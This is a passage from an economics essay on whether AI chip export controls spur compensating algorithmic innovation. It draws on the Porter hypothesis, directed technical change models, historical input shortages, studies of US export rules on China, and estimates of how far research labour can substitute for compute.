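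*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that regulation prompts innovation, from a strong version, that the innovation often more than covers the cost of the regulation. For chip restrictions, the weak version corresponds to the research test, and the strong version is close to the capability test.

The usual objection to the strong version is that firms would already have made any innovation that paid for itself. Porter answered that firms do not always make the best choices, and later economists have suggested reasons why. Managers may put off an investment because its costs come now and its benefits later. Firms in an industry may also do too little research because competitors would capture part of the return, until a rule forces them all to adopt cleaner technology.

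In Acemoglu's model, the strong version holds when an industry starts with little or no regulation. Once pollution taxes are high, firms may already be using green technology beyond the point where it adds to output. He applies the claim to whole industries, since no rule can raise the profits of a single firm that is already maximising them.

Good evidence supports the weak version. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that a 1% increase in the cost of controlling pollution was associated with a 0.15% increase in research spending, but not with more patents overall. Several later studies that counted only environmental patents did find an increase.

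The evidence for the strong version is weaker. Ambec and colleagues describe a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries that found environmental innovation improved business performance, but not enough to offset the direct cost of regulation. Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney thought the costs were even larger in the United States. *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports that they compared $102 billion of spending on pollution control in 1992 with estimated savings of less than $2 billion.

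Some of these studies may have measured the effects too soon. In 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, stricter regulation lowered productivity in the first year, but gains by the third and fourth years more than made up for the loss. This is the best evidence in the survey for a delayed backfire, though the gains were modest. A country trying to catch up in AI also faces competitors that keep improving during the years it takes to adjust.

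Chip controls meet only some of Porter and van der Linde's conditions for good regulation. They leave firms free to choose how to adapt, but they change often, which creates the uncertainty that a regulator is supposed to avoid. Joshua Gans raised a further objection that applies directly to chips. In another instance of the market size effect, a tighter cap on emissions reduces the use of fossil fuels, so a method for burning them more efficiently has less fuel to save.

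### Applying the theorem to compute

The derivation that follows is not in Acemoglu's paper, but it uses his definition. Let C be a developer's compute and A its algorithmic efficiency, so that its effective compute is AC. Let f(AC) be the value that the developer gets from that effective compute, with all its other inputs held fixed. One more unit of compute is then worth

∂f/∂C = A f′(AC)

To see how better algorithms change this, differentiate with respect to A:

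∂²f/∂A∂C = f′(AC) + AC f″(AC)

Since f′ is positive, the result is negative only if

R = −AC f″(AC)/f′(AC) > 1

R measures how quickly additional effective compute loses value to the developer as the developer gets more of it. When algorithms improve by 1%, each chip does 1% more work, but each unit of that work loses R% of its value. If R is above 1, each chip becomes less valuable overall, so algorithmic progress is strongly compute-saving, and by Acemoglu's theorem a chip shortage makes better algorithms more valuable. If R is below 1, a shortage makes them less valuable.

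Whether R exceeds 1 depends on what the developer is rewarded for. The loss measures a model's errors in predicting text. As effective compute grows, the loss falls toward a minimum, and the part above the minimum shrinks as a power of effective compute. The table compares a developer rewarded for a lower loss with two others. In the table, x is AC, and k, a and p are positive constants.

| What raises the developer's reward | f(x) | R | Payoff to better algorithms when compute is cut |
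|---|---|---|---|
| A lower loss | −k·x^(−a) | 1 + a | Rises |
| Each doubling of effective compute, equally | log x | 1 | Stays the same |
| A rising power of effective compute | x^p | 1 − p | Falls |

The first row follows from differentiating f twice. The first derivative is ak·x^(−a−1) and the second is −a(a+1)k·x^(−a−2), so R is 1 + a. For x^p the same steps give 1 − p.

Even when the reward is a lower loss, R is only slightly above 1. In one well-known set of estimates, quoted by Hao and Merrill (2026) in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, excess loss falls with the 0.34 power of a model's size and the 0.28 power of its training data. If the developer balances size and data optimally, a is about 0.15. Cutting compute to a quarter then raises the benefit of a small improvement in algorithms by about 24%.

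That would be enough to meet the research test if research cost no more than before, although research on algorithms itself needs compute. It would not be enough for the capability test. Suppose the laboratory improved its algorithms until it had as much effective compute as before the cut. Another 1% of effective compute would then be worth the same as before, but finding another 1% of efficiency would cost more, because the laboratory would already have made the cheaper improvements. The laboratory would therefore stop before it regained its old level of effective compute. For example, if each doubling of efficiency costs twice as much as the last and a is 0.15, the laboratory raises its efficiency by about 20% and its effective compute falls to 30% of what it was.

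The same reasoning holds if laboratories learn from one another, since each still weighs the value of another 1% improvement against its own cost of finding it. A market failure is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for a chip shortage to increase effective compute. Output could rise in Acemoglu's example because his machines replaced workers, whereas a better algorithm usually makes each chip do more rather than replacing it. For a shortage to increase effective compute in this model, past improvements would have to make later ones cheaper, or a group of laboratories would have to go from all investing little to all investing heavily.

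### What developers are paid for

Customers pay for a model that meets their needs, not for lower loss itself. Hao and Merrill analyze a monopoly developer whose customers each need a model of some minimum quality. As quality improves, the price customers will pay approaches a ceiling, rises with the logarithm of quality, or rises as a power of quality, depending on how those needs are distributed. These three cases correspond, in order, to the three rows of the table, with R above, equal to and below 1.

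They then asked which version fits actual spending. The compute used to train leading models was growing about fivefold a year. A profit-maximising developer would expand that fast only if the price rose as a power of quality, with hardly any diminishing returns. This implies an R of about 0.88. In their analysis, better AI models also sell more, which lowers R further. If this is right, algorithmic progress makes chips more valuable, and a chip shortage discourages that progress.

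The inference holds only if developers judged their spending correctly. Hao and Merrill regard the logarithmic case as a reasonable default, but in that case developers have been overspending. Hao and Merrill also leave out competition, which might push developers to spend more than a monopolist would.

Prices give some independent support for a value of R below 1. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the price of using a model rises with the 0.43 power of its training cost. If a developer's earnings followed the same rule, R would be 0.57, and cutting compute to a quarter would lower the payoff to better algorithms by about 45%. But expensive models may differ from cheap ones in other ways that customers pay for, so the effect of training compute on price could be smaller than this estimate.

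For serving customers with an existing model, as opposed to training a better one, R can be estimated from how demand responds to price. If a 1% price cut raises use by ε%, R is 1/ε. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied sales of tokens, the fragments of text by which developers charge for the use of their models. Comparing companies that offered the same openly available models, they estimated ε at 1.08 to 1.11, which would make R about 0.9. However, much of that response comes from customers switching between sellers, so ε must be smaller for the market as a whole. They think it is probably below 1 in the short run, which puts R above 1. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens sold through the marketplace OpenRouter, also found that overall demand responds weakly to price, though use of some very cheap models rose sharply.

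A shortage of chips is therefore more likely to encourage research into running existing models cheaply than research into training better ones. This difference may shrink over longer periods. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4, which led the field in 2023, fell about 1,000-fold in two years, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant because they moved to better models.

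The balance also differs between uses. Programmers mostly choose models close to the best available, while people who need translations settle for much weaker ones. A laboratory that sells translation soon earns little from additional effective compute, so R is high and a shortage gives it a strong reason to economise. A state-funded laboratory might have a similar incentive if its government wanted a model just good enough for a particular weapon. With fewer chips, it would have to find better algorithms to reach the same standard, and it would keep looking until the cost exceeded what the government would pay.

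## What happened when firms in other industries lost an input

In theory, a shortage leads inventors to find ways to use less of the scarce input when firms cannot easily replace it, and to improve the replacement when they can. Economists have tested this on industries that suddenly lost an input through war, an oil shock or another country's export controls. Most measured how much firms invented after the loss, and far fewer measured whether the firms or their country ended up better off.

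### British cotton mills in the American Civil War

In 1860 British mills bought 77% of their raw cotton from the United States and 17% from India. After the Civil War broke out in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the southern ports, and the British cotton industry's output fell by as much as half. Mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and had shorter fibres and seeds that were harder to remove. The gins that American growers used to remove seeds tended to cut up the Indian fibres.

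Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, used British patents from 1855 to 1876 to study how inventors responded when the American Civil War cut Britain's supply of American cotton. Three kinds of machine mattered most for using Indian cotton: gins, carding machines that removed dirt, and machines that opened and cleaned the packed cotton. Before the war, they accounted for about 4–6% of the cotton preparation and spinning patents Hanlon counted. Their share passed 15% during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back to 6% by 1867. Patents for the other 19 kinds of spinning technology did not increase.

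Inventors were therefore improving a substitute for the scarce input. Acemoglu's model predicts this when the elasticity of substitution (σ), here between the two kinds of cotton, is above 1. An earlier estimate was 1.96, and Hanlon's estimates were above 5.5 but imprecise.

When σ is above 2, the model also predicts that the scarce input will end up cheaper, relative to its substitute, than before the shortage. Cotton prices roughly followed this prediction. Indian cotton lost value relative to American cotton early in the war, but its relative price began to recover in late 1862 and stayed at or above the pre-war level until 1874. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but the supplies were too small to attract many inventors, and their relative prices stayed low. The contrast suggests that the new machines raised the value of Indian cotton.

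Other records support the patent counts, which would be weak evidence alone because one patent can be worth far more than another. Dobson & Barlow, a large maker of textile machinery, went through four gin designs in four years and took orders to alter at least 1,085 existing carding machines. By Hanlon's calculation, mills wasted 19–30% less of their Indian cotton in 1868 than in 1862.

This case meets the research test if research into a substitute counts. It does not clearly meet the capability test, because output fell so far during the war. Production recovered soon after the war, while American supplies were still low, and the new machines probably helped. But a return to the old level is not a gain over what the mills would have produced in peacetime. The gap test does not apply, because the Union was blockading the South, not Britain.

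### Oil, rare earths and political risk

Oil was much harder to replace. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, estimated that American producers could hardly substitute capital or labour for energy in the short run. The economists could therefore infer the state of energy-saving technology from prices and fuel use. If a given output takes an almost fixed amount of useful energy, and fuel use per unit of output falls by a third, each unit of fuel must be supplying about 50% more useful energy. By this measure, energy-saving technology began to improve rapidly when oil prices jumped in the 1970s.

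Here invention saved the scarce input, as the theory predicts when σ is far below 1. But other research seems to have suffered. In an earlier working paper, *Energy-Saving Technical Change*, the same economists found that energy-saving technology tended to advance faster in periods when capital- and labour-saving technology advanced more slowly. The oil shocks therefore meet the research test, but the trade-off is evidence against a gain in overall capability. Hassler and colleagues concluded that consumption can keep growing even if energy prices rise for ever. Such an economy can still be poorer than it would have been with cheap oil.

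Their measure may also include some substitution, such as haulage firms replacing old lorries with more economical models already on sale. The fuel-economy standards Congress passed in 1975 pushed carmakers in the same direction as the oil price did.

The rare earth shortage of 2010 is closer to chip controls, because a government caused it deliberately. Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. China, which then mined nearly all of the world's supply, cut its export quotas. Laura Alfaro and co-authors found in a 2025 study that the cuts led to new sources of supply and to more innovation worldwide in industries that use a lot of rare earths, according to *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

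New mines elsewhere are a substitute for Chinese supply. Innovation by users is harder to classify because a magnet maker that patents more may be using less of the metal, switching to another material or making better magnets. The result is relevant to the research test but doesn't show whether the users ended up better off. In a review of how knowledge spreads through multinational companies, Alfaro and co-authors call the net effects of controls uncertain, because companies respond by redirecting innovation and rearranging their supply chains.

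Firms may also start inventing before they lose an input. Flynn, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Foreign Political Risk and Technological Change*, measured how exposed each American industry was to political trouble, such as internal conflict or expropriation, in the countries it imported from. Patenting increased in the years after an industry's exposure rose, and not before. In a wider sample of countries, the response was much stronger when the trouble was in a country that was not an ally, and often indistinguishable from zero when it was in an allied one. Firms had reason to treat the two differently, because a rise in political risk made a new trade barrier nearly 15 percentage points more likely between non-allies than between allies.

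In the model, firms invest in making domestic production, a substitute for imports, more productive so that they need to import less. The trade data fit this account. When a country became riskier, its exports fell most in the sectors that had been selling to innovative markets. The direction of innovation is less clear for minerals, because the patent count included any patent that mentioned the mineral.

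The response came largely from markets that already had a large stock of innovation. A small economy might not be able to overcome a shortage through innovation, but China files more patents than any other country and can probably at least try. Flynn and colleagues provide evidence on the research test and self-reliance, but not on the capability test.

### The 2007 US rule on exports to China

The most direct evidence on export controls comes from a rule that the US imposed on China 15 years before it restricted AI chips. From June 2007, American exporters needed a licence to sell China certain products with both civilian and military uses if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer would use them for military purposes. Many exporters could not work out their customers' links to the Chinese military, so they avoided such sales altogether.

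A July 2006 draft of the rule listed 77 categories of goods. After public comments, officials reviewed how useful each was to the military, how much of it the US exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. They dropped 18 and controlled the other 59, which included semiconductors.

Liu and colleagues used the dropped goods to estimate what would have happened without the rule. They counted a Chinese firm as affected if it had imported any of the 59 controlled goods before 2007. They compared these firms with firms that had imported some of the 18 dropped goods and none of the 59. They took the change in the affected firms after 2007 and subtracted the change in the comparison firms, a method called difference-in-differences. If the affected firms went from 10 patents to 16 while the comparison firms went from 10 to 13, the estimated effect would be 3 patents. The data cover about 10,000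 firms from 2000 to 2013.

| Outcome | Change in affected firms relative to comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the US | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on patent applications | +30.4% |
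| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

The percentages are approximate. Liu and colleagues estimated each one separately on a transformed scale, which is why the figure for all patents can be lower than the figure for either part.

The rule cut off supply, and other countries did not make up the loss. Research at the affected firms increased quickly and kept growing for several years, mostly at those that were privately owned. It covered much more than the goods they had lost, so the firms were probably changing their products and processes as well as trying to replace particular components. The number of patents that the Chinese authorities later granted also increased. Simple copying is unlikely to explain this, because since 2008 Chinese law has barred patents on technology already known abroad.

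Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods responded more narrowly. Their patent applications related to those goods rose by 361%, while their other applications did not increase significantly. The percentage is large because the suppliers had filed very few such applications before. The increase was 0.07 applications per firm per year, or about 92 a year across the 1,321 affected suppliers.

The estimate may also be too high. The tax records that identify each firm's suppliers began only in 2014, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that the same firms had been suppliers all along. If a company invented a replacement and became a supplier after 2007 as a result, they would attribute its invention to the rule.

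The main results depend somewhat on the method. When Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a similar unaffected one, the increases in patents and inventors remained statistically significant, but the increase in R&D spending did not. Another method required complete records for every firm, so it used a much smaller sample. The increase in patents related to the controlled goods was still significant under that method, but the increase in all patents was not.

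Officials kept the militarily useful goods on the list, so the choice of goods was not random either. The Chinese government had its own reasons to support research in those fields, and in 2006 it adopted a 15-year plan to develop more technology at home. Bias in the other direction is also possible, because the comparison firms had just seen their own imports on a draft list of controlled goods. If political risk alone prompts innovation, as Flynn and colleagues found, these firms may have increased their research too, and the study would understate the effect of the rule.

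The study is strong evidence for a yes on the research test. Its only evidence on the capability test is the firms' own results, which were slightly worse. Their sales and capital fell relative to the comparison firms, and their profits did not change significantly. The study does not address the gap test. *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026) presents the study as a warning that controls may backfire. Wen is one of the study's four authors, and the study does not settle whether the extra innovation raised productivity.

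### Chinese companies on the Entity List

The US also restricts sales to particular organisations. Suppliers need a licence to send certain American goods and technology to anyone on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The list had 3 Chinese firms in 1997 and 345 in 2022. The US added the best known of them, the telecommunications company Huawei, in 2019.

World Bank economists Cao, de Nicola and colleagues found in *Technological Decoupling?* (2024) that listing reduced innovation. They matched listed firms with unlisted ones in the same sector that had similar patenting histories. After listing, firms filed 9.9% fewer patents than their matches. The gap was 14.0% when the economists gave more weight to frequently cited patents.

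Firms that had previously worked with American inventors accounted for the whole decline. The other firms did no worse after listing, and by some measures filed more patents than before. Firms that already held many patents lost less, as did firms in sectors where China was close to the US in technology. This suggests that the listed firms suffered mainly from losing access to people with knowledge they lacked.

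The effects spread to firms that were not on the list. Cao and colleagues used patent citations to work out which fields of technology draw on which others. Patenting fell modestly among unlisted Chinese firms in the same fields as important listed ones, and it also fell in fields that build on those technologies, but it rose in the fields that the listed firms drew on. Similarly, Han, Jiang and Mei found that sanctioned firms and the firms downstream of them lost profits and innovated less, while firms upstream became more productive and did more original research. The suppliers that Liu and colleagues studied fit this pattern too. All three groups found that controls encourage innovation among firms that could help replace what China has lost.

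The listed firms therefore fail the research test, though some of the firms behind them pass it. Cao and colleagues also provide a little evidence on the gap test. American firms in the affected fields patented about as much as before, although those with Chinese collaborators patented less. If patents are a fair guide, the listed Chinese firms fell further behind.

Patent counts could exaggerate the damage, because a company that has lost its foreign customers has less reason to patent abroad. A company that works for the military may also prefer secrecy. Cao and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by counting each invention once, wherever the firm first filed it, but they could not count inventions that firms kept secret.

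### Knowledge that arrives with imports

A country that imports advanced goods also learns from them, for instance when engineers take a machine apart or the supplier teaches customers how to use it. An export control can cut off this knowledge along with the goods, and the loss does not appear in a count of how much research the target country does.

Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, tried to measure how much trade spreads knowledge. They tracked knowledge through patent citations, reasoning that Chinese inventors who cite American patents have learned something from American technology. Trade and citations tend to rise together, but this could be because countries with good ideas also sell more goods. They therefore looked at changes in trade that had other causes, such as better aircraft, which cut trade costs more between some countries than others. They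 estimated that a 1% increase in trade leads to about 0.3% more citations.

Ma and colleagues built this estimate into a model of the world economy in which firms choose how much research to do. In the model, an export control gives firms in the targeted country more to gain from research, because they face less foreign competition, and gives firms in the country imposing it less to gain, because they lose customers. They represented US controls as a 30% tax on exports to China in six sectors that make goods with military uses. The table gives the long-run percentage changes.

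| Sector | R&D in China | Technology in China | R&D in the US | Technology in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | −1.2 | −2.2 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Electrical equipment | 0.0 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Machinery | +0.4 | −0.7 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Chemicals | +0.8 | −0.9 | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| Rubber and plastics | 0.0 | −1.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Aircraft, ships and trains | +7.2 | +0.8 | −4.2 | −0.8 |

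In machinery and chemicals, Chinese firms do more research but end up with worse technology, because the extra research does not make up for the knowledge they lose. In computers and electronics, the sector that includes chips, the restriction fails even the research test. This is probably because Chinese electronics firms use American components, so a tax on those components raises their costs and reduces their sales. The exception is aircraft, ships and trains, where China's technology improves while America's declines, so the restriction meets all three tests. Even there, a 100% tax would leave China's technology worse.

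The 30% tax lowers economy-wide real income by 0.39% in China and 0.06% in the US. When Ma and colleagues held research fixed in every country, China's loss was 0.42%, so letting firms adjust their research recovered only about a fourteenth of the loss. In a 2026 version of the paper, they again concluded that US controls slow technical progress in both countries, because China loses knowledge and the US does less R&D.

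The result depends on whether trade spreads knowledge. In a simplified version of the model with two initially identical countries and no knowledge passing between them, a small export tax improves the target's technology and worsens the sender's. This is the backfire critics of controls expect, although the target's income still falls. When trade does spread knowledge, the tax worsens technology in both countries. The case for a backfire is therefore strongest where the target can learn little from the restricted goods or can get the same knowledge another way.

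Chip controls could cause a larger loss of knowledge in chipmaking than in the design of AI models. A Chinese chipmaker can learn something about chips by buying them, but AI developers also learn from published papers and from models that anyone can download, and chip controls stop neither. The economic model is also only a rough guide to chip controls because a 30% tax is much milder than a ban, and the computers and electronics sector covers everything from phones to laboratory instruments.

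Some independent evidence suggests that controls hurt firms in the country that imposes them. An analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cited by the think tank CEPA, found that controls on China had reduced American suppliers' market value by $130 billion and lowered their profitability and employment. Lower profits may lead to less research, as in Ma and colleagues' model, but a fall in share prices doesn't show that firms have cut research.

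### How more patents can go with a weaker economy

Liu and colleagues found that a US control increased innovation in Chinese firms, while Ma and colleagues calculated that such controls slow China's technical progress. These findings can both be right, partly because a firm can do more research and file more patents without becoming more capable. If a firm used to import a sensor and now spends two years developing its own, its R&D spending and patent count rise, but it has only replaced the sensor it lost, and the replacement may be worse.

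The opposite happened when China opened to trade earlier. Ma and colleagues calculated that between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s, research grew more slowly but technology improved faster in the Chinese sectors that faced the most new competition from imports. They cite several empirical studies that found the same pattern.

Patents have other weaknesses as a measure. Firms in some fields patent far more readily than firms in others, and firms can split one invention into several applications. Governments may also pay firms to file. Liu and colleagues allowed for local subsidies by comparing firms within the same county and year, and Cao and colleagues used citations to give important patents more weight. But neither adjustment shows whether an invention made its owner more productive. Hanlon's figures on wasted cotton are more convincing here because they measure how well the machines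 performed.

A comparison between firms can also miss a loss that affects the whole economy. Suppose that affected firms and comparison firms both have technology at a level of 100, and that ordinary progress would take both to 120. A restriction then reduces the foreign knowledge reaching the country, which lowers every firm's level by 15 points, and the affected firms recover 10 of them through extra research. The affected firms reach 115 and the comparison firms 105. Difference-in-differences would show a gain of 10 points because the shared loss cancels out, although every firm is worse off than it would have been without the restriction. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that such losses are realistic, since China's technology also declined in the sectors that the US had not controlled.

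If the affected firms hired their extra inventors from the comparison firms, patents would rise in one group and fall in the other. The measured effect would then be twice the number of patents that moved, even though the country as a whole had gained none.

The difference between Liu and colleagues' results and the World Bank's probably has more to do with what the firms lost. The 2007 rule took away certain products but left firms free to work with American inventors. Firms put on the Entity List lost some of those collaborators, and listing harmed innovation only where such collaborations had existed. The firms also differed, since the US lists companies individually, often large and innovative ones, whereas the 2007 rule affected thousands of ordinary importers. Controls on AI chips resemble the 2007 rule in restricting a product, but some Chinese AI companies are also on the Entity List.

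Evidence on whole economies, or at least on firms' output, mostly suggests that restrictions don't backfire. A Columbia Business School (2021) research brief covering 2000 to 2019 reports that technological decoupling from the US made Chinese firms less efficient and less valuable, without damaging American companies. Liu and colleagues also cite research that found falling output and real income in North Korea after trade sanctions, and harm to Russian firms from the 2022 export bans. Russian firms sanctioned after 2014 benefited, but because their government subsidised them.

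The historical case that best supports induced innovation is France during the Napoleonic Wars. Réka Juhász found in 2018 that a blockade which kept out British goods led French firms to adopt mechanised cotton spinning, with lasting benefits for industry. But she compared better-protected regions of France with less protected ones, so her result does not show that France as a whole gained from the blockade. French firms were also adopting machines that already existed in Britain, an option that a country at the frontier of a technology does not have.

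Inventors in these industries also had an advantage over AI laboratories short of chips, because they could keep experimenting. A Lancashire engineer needed only some Indian cotton to test a new gin.

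## How far research effort can replace compute

Because AI researchers have to test their ideas on chips, a shortage can make chip-saving methods both more valuable and harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. It cites similar estimates for Chinese companies.

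### The AI research production function

A production function is a formula that gives the output from each combination of inputs. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu set one out for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. The output is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency, A, improves:

improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

K is research compute, L is research labour, and F combines them into a single measure of research effort. The constant θ sets the scale. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. If φ is below 1, percentage improvements in A become harder to find as A rises, and if φ is above 1, they become easier to find.

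Research effort depends on how well labour can stand in for compute:

F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research compute and research labour. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending at a leading laboratory. The table uses that share as γ and shows the effect of cutting a laboratory's research compute to a quarter of its original level.

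| σ | Research effort left with the same staff | Staff needed to restore the old research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | 33% | No number is enough |
| 1 | 40% | 16 times as many |
| 2 | 44% | 4 times as many |
| 2.58 | 46% | 3.5 times as many |

With the same staff, the laboratory loses more than half of its research effort at every σ in the table. The value of σ makes a larger difference to whether hiring can make up the loss. When σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers would bring research effort back to only 38% of its old level.

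### Two estimates from the same spending

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of four laboratories (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek), each covering one laboratory in one year between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each laboratory chose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wanted to do, which let them estimate σ from how much the mix changed as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes.

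They also tried a version that counts experiments instead of raw compute. If researchers have to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, each experiment needs more compute as those models grow. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

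An invented example shows how the same history can give such different estimates of σ. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to pay, and laboratories respond by using six times as much compute per researcher. Spending on compute then triples relative to pay despite the lower price, so σ is about 2.6. Suppose also that the largest model now takes ten times as much compute to train. An experiment that uses a tenth of that compute costs five times as much as before relative to pay, and each researcher gets 40% fewer such experiments. If the input is measured in these experiments instead of compute, σ is about 0.3, because spending has tripled while the price has risen fivefold.

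Which version is right depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that they don't. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. Whitfill and Wu point out, however, that accounting for the size of training runs completely changed their estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

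Their data are too weak to settle the matter. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate which implies that OpenAI used nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs, although the press report may have counted some experiments as training. The fixed ratio is most damaging to the version that counts experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of experiments near the largest size never changes, so the data cannot show how laboratories respond when it does.

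The other figures are rough too, because the headcounts include people who do no research and many of the salaries come from job advertisements and similar sources. The estimate of 2.58 fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. The last figure would make compute and labour weak complements. The estimates of σ also come from a period when compute was becoming cheaper, and laboratories that suddenly lost most of their chips might respond differently.

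Another guide comes from American manufacturing, where one study put σ between labour and capital at 0.7. Forethought calculates that if AI research were similar, and compute and labour had equal weight, unlimited labour could make it only about six times as fast. Forethought considers any limit below ten implausible, because with enough skilled labour a laboratory could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early and optimise all its software. This implies that σ is above about 0.77, and Forethought thinks it most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. The argument relies on informed guesses by people in the field, and a sceptic could accept the sixfold limit.

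Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this more directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they invent. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues were still asking laboratories to run such experiments.

### The incentive to save compute and the cost of doing so

In Acemoglu's model, inventors have a strong incentive to save scarce compute when other inputs are poor substitutes for it (a low σ). But a low σ also raises the cost of any research that relies on experiments.

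A calculation based on his model shows how the two effects compare. As before, a restriction cuts an economy's compute to a quarter. Assume that research into saving labour needs no compute, and that σ is the same in research as in the rest of AI development. If σ is 0.5, compute-saving methods become four times as profitable relative to labour-saving ones, while a chip becomes 16 times as valuable relative to a researcher. If compute made up two thirds of the cost of compute-saving research before the cut, the relative cost of that research rises by a factor of

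(2/3 × √16 + 1/3)² = 9

The payoff per dollar spent on research therefore falls to 4/9 of what it was. The table gives the same comparison for other values of σ, and for research in which compute makes up a fifth of the cost. All figures are relative to labour-saving research, and 1 means no change.

| σ | Payoff to compute-saving research | Its cost, if compute was two thirds of the cost | Payoff per dollar, if compute was two thirds | Payoff per dollar, if compute was one fifth |
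|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 | 0.44 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

When σ is 2, the shortage hardly raises the cost of research, but inventors have less reason to save compute. When σ is 0.5, they have a strong reason to save it, but research that relies heavily on experiments costs too much, so the shortage attracts inventors only to projects in which compute previously made up less than a third of the cost.

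These assumptions are somewhat too pessimistic about compute-saving research. Labour-saving research also needs some compute, so its cost would rise too, and σ might be higher in research than elsewhere. Suppose compute is hard to replace in the finished product (σ = 0.5) but fairly easy to replace in research (σ = 2). Compute-saving methods then become four times as profitable, while research into them costs only 2.7 times as much, even if compute made up two thirds of its cost. This is the most favourable case for induced innovation, and Forethought's argument about smaller and better experiments gives some reason to think it is possible.

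### The compute behind 36 innovations

If many useful ideas take little compute to test, a shortage of chips would hold back research less. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations in the initial training of language models. All were used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading openly available models of 2024, or in their predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett used the original publication to estimate how many arithmetic operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

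An advance that takes few operations to develop can still require faster hardware than one that takes many. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of experiments that used about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. ZeRO, a method of spreading training over many chips, took a negligible number of operations, but developing it required hardware about as fast as 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

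Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps. A cap on total operations at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its leading model of 2019, would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap on hardware at the speed of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that caps on compute would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically by themselves, and that US export controls were unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already had enough hardware for this kind of research.

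Nine of the 36 innovations took hardly any computing operations to develop. Several of these did the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors could check whether the results would be as good without training a whole model, though they still needed enough chips for short tests. Such research is a likely response to a chip shortage because it saves compute and uses little of it.

However, the count doesn't show how quickly a small laboratory could have made these innovations. A team with eight H100s might have made any one of about 18 innovations, but a laboratory with thousands of chips can pursue all of them at once. The production function describes the rate of progress, and Barnett's evidence doesn't show how much a cap would lower that rate.

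The published experiments also leave out failed attempts and much of the later testing at larger scale. If a team tried nine failed ideas for each one it published, the discovery could have taken several times as much compute as Barnett counted. But researchers with less compute would probably have run smaller experiments and given up on bad ideas sooner. The sample also leaves out inventions that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret, and counts a minor improvement the same as a major one.

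Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. Hardware speed grew about 2.1-fold a year across the sample, while the compute that a dollar could buy grew only 1.3-fold. If these trends continued until 2028, the median innovation would use about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might slow progress. But researchers may have used more compute simply because they had more, so the trend does not show how much they needed. Barnett expects that under strict caps they would turn to ideas that take less compute to test.

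### AI agents as research labour

AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks on their own, now do some of the work of AI researchers. Because agents run on chips, a chip restriction reduces the supply of research labour as well as the number of experiments. A chip that is running an agent also can't be used for an experiment.

The next table shows how much research effort remains after a laboratory's compute for both experiments and agents falls to a quarter. It assumes that agents and people are interchangeable and that compute for experiments has a weight of two thirds, as before.

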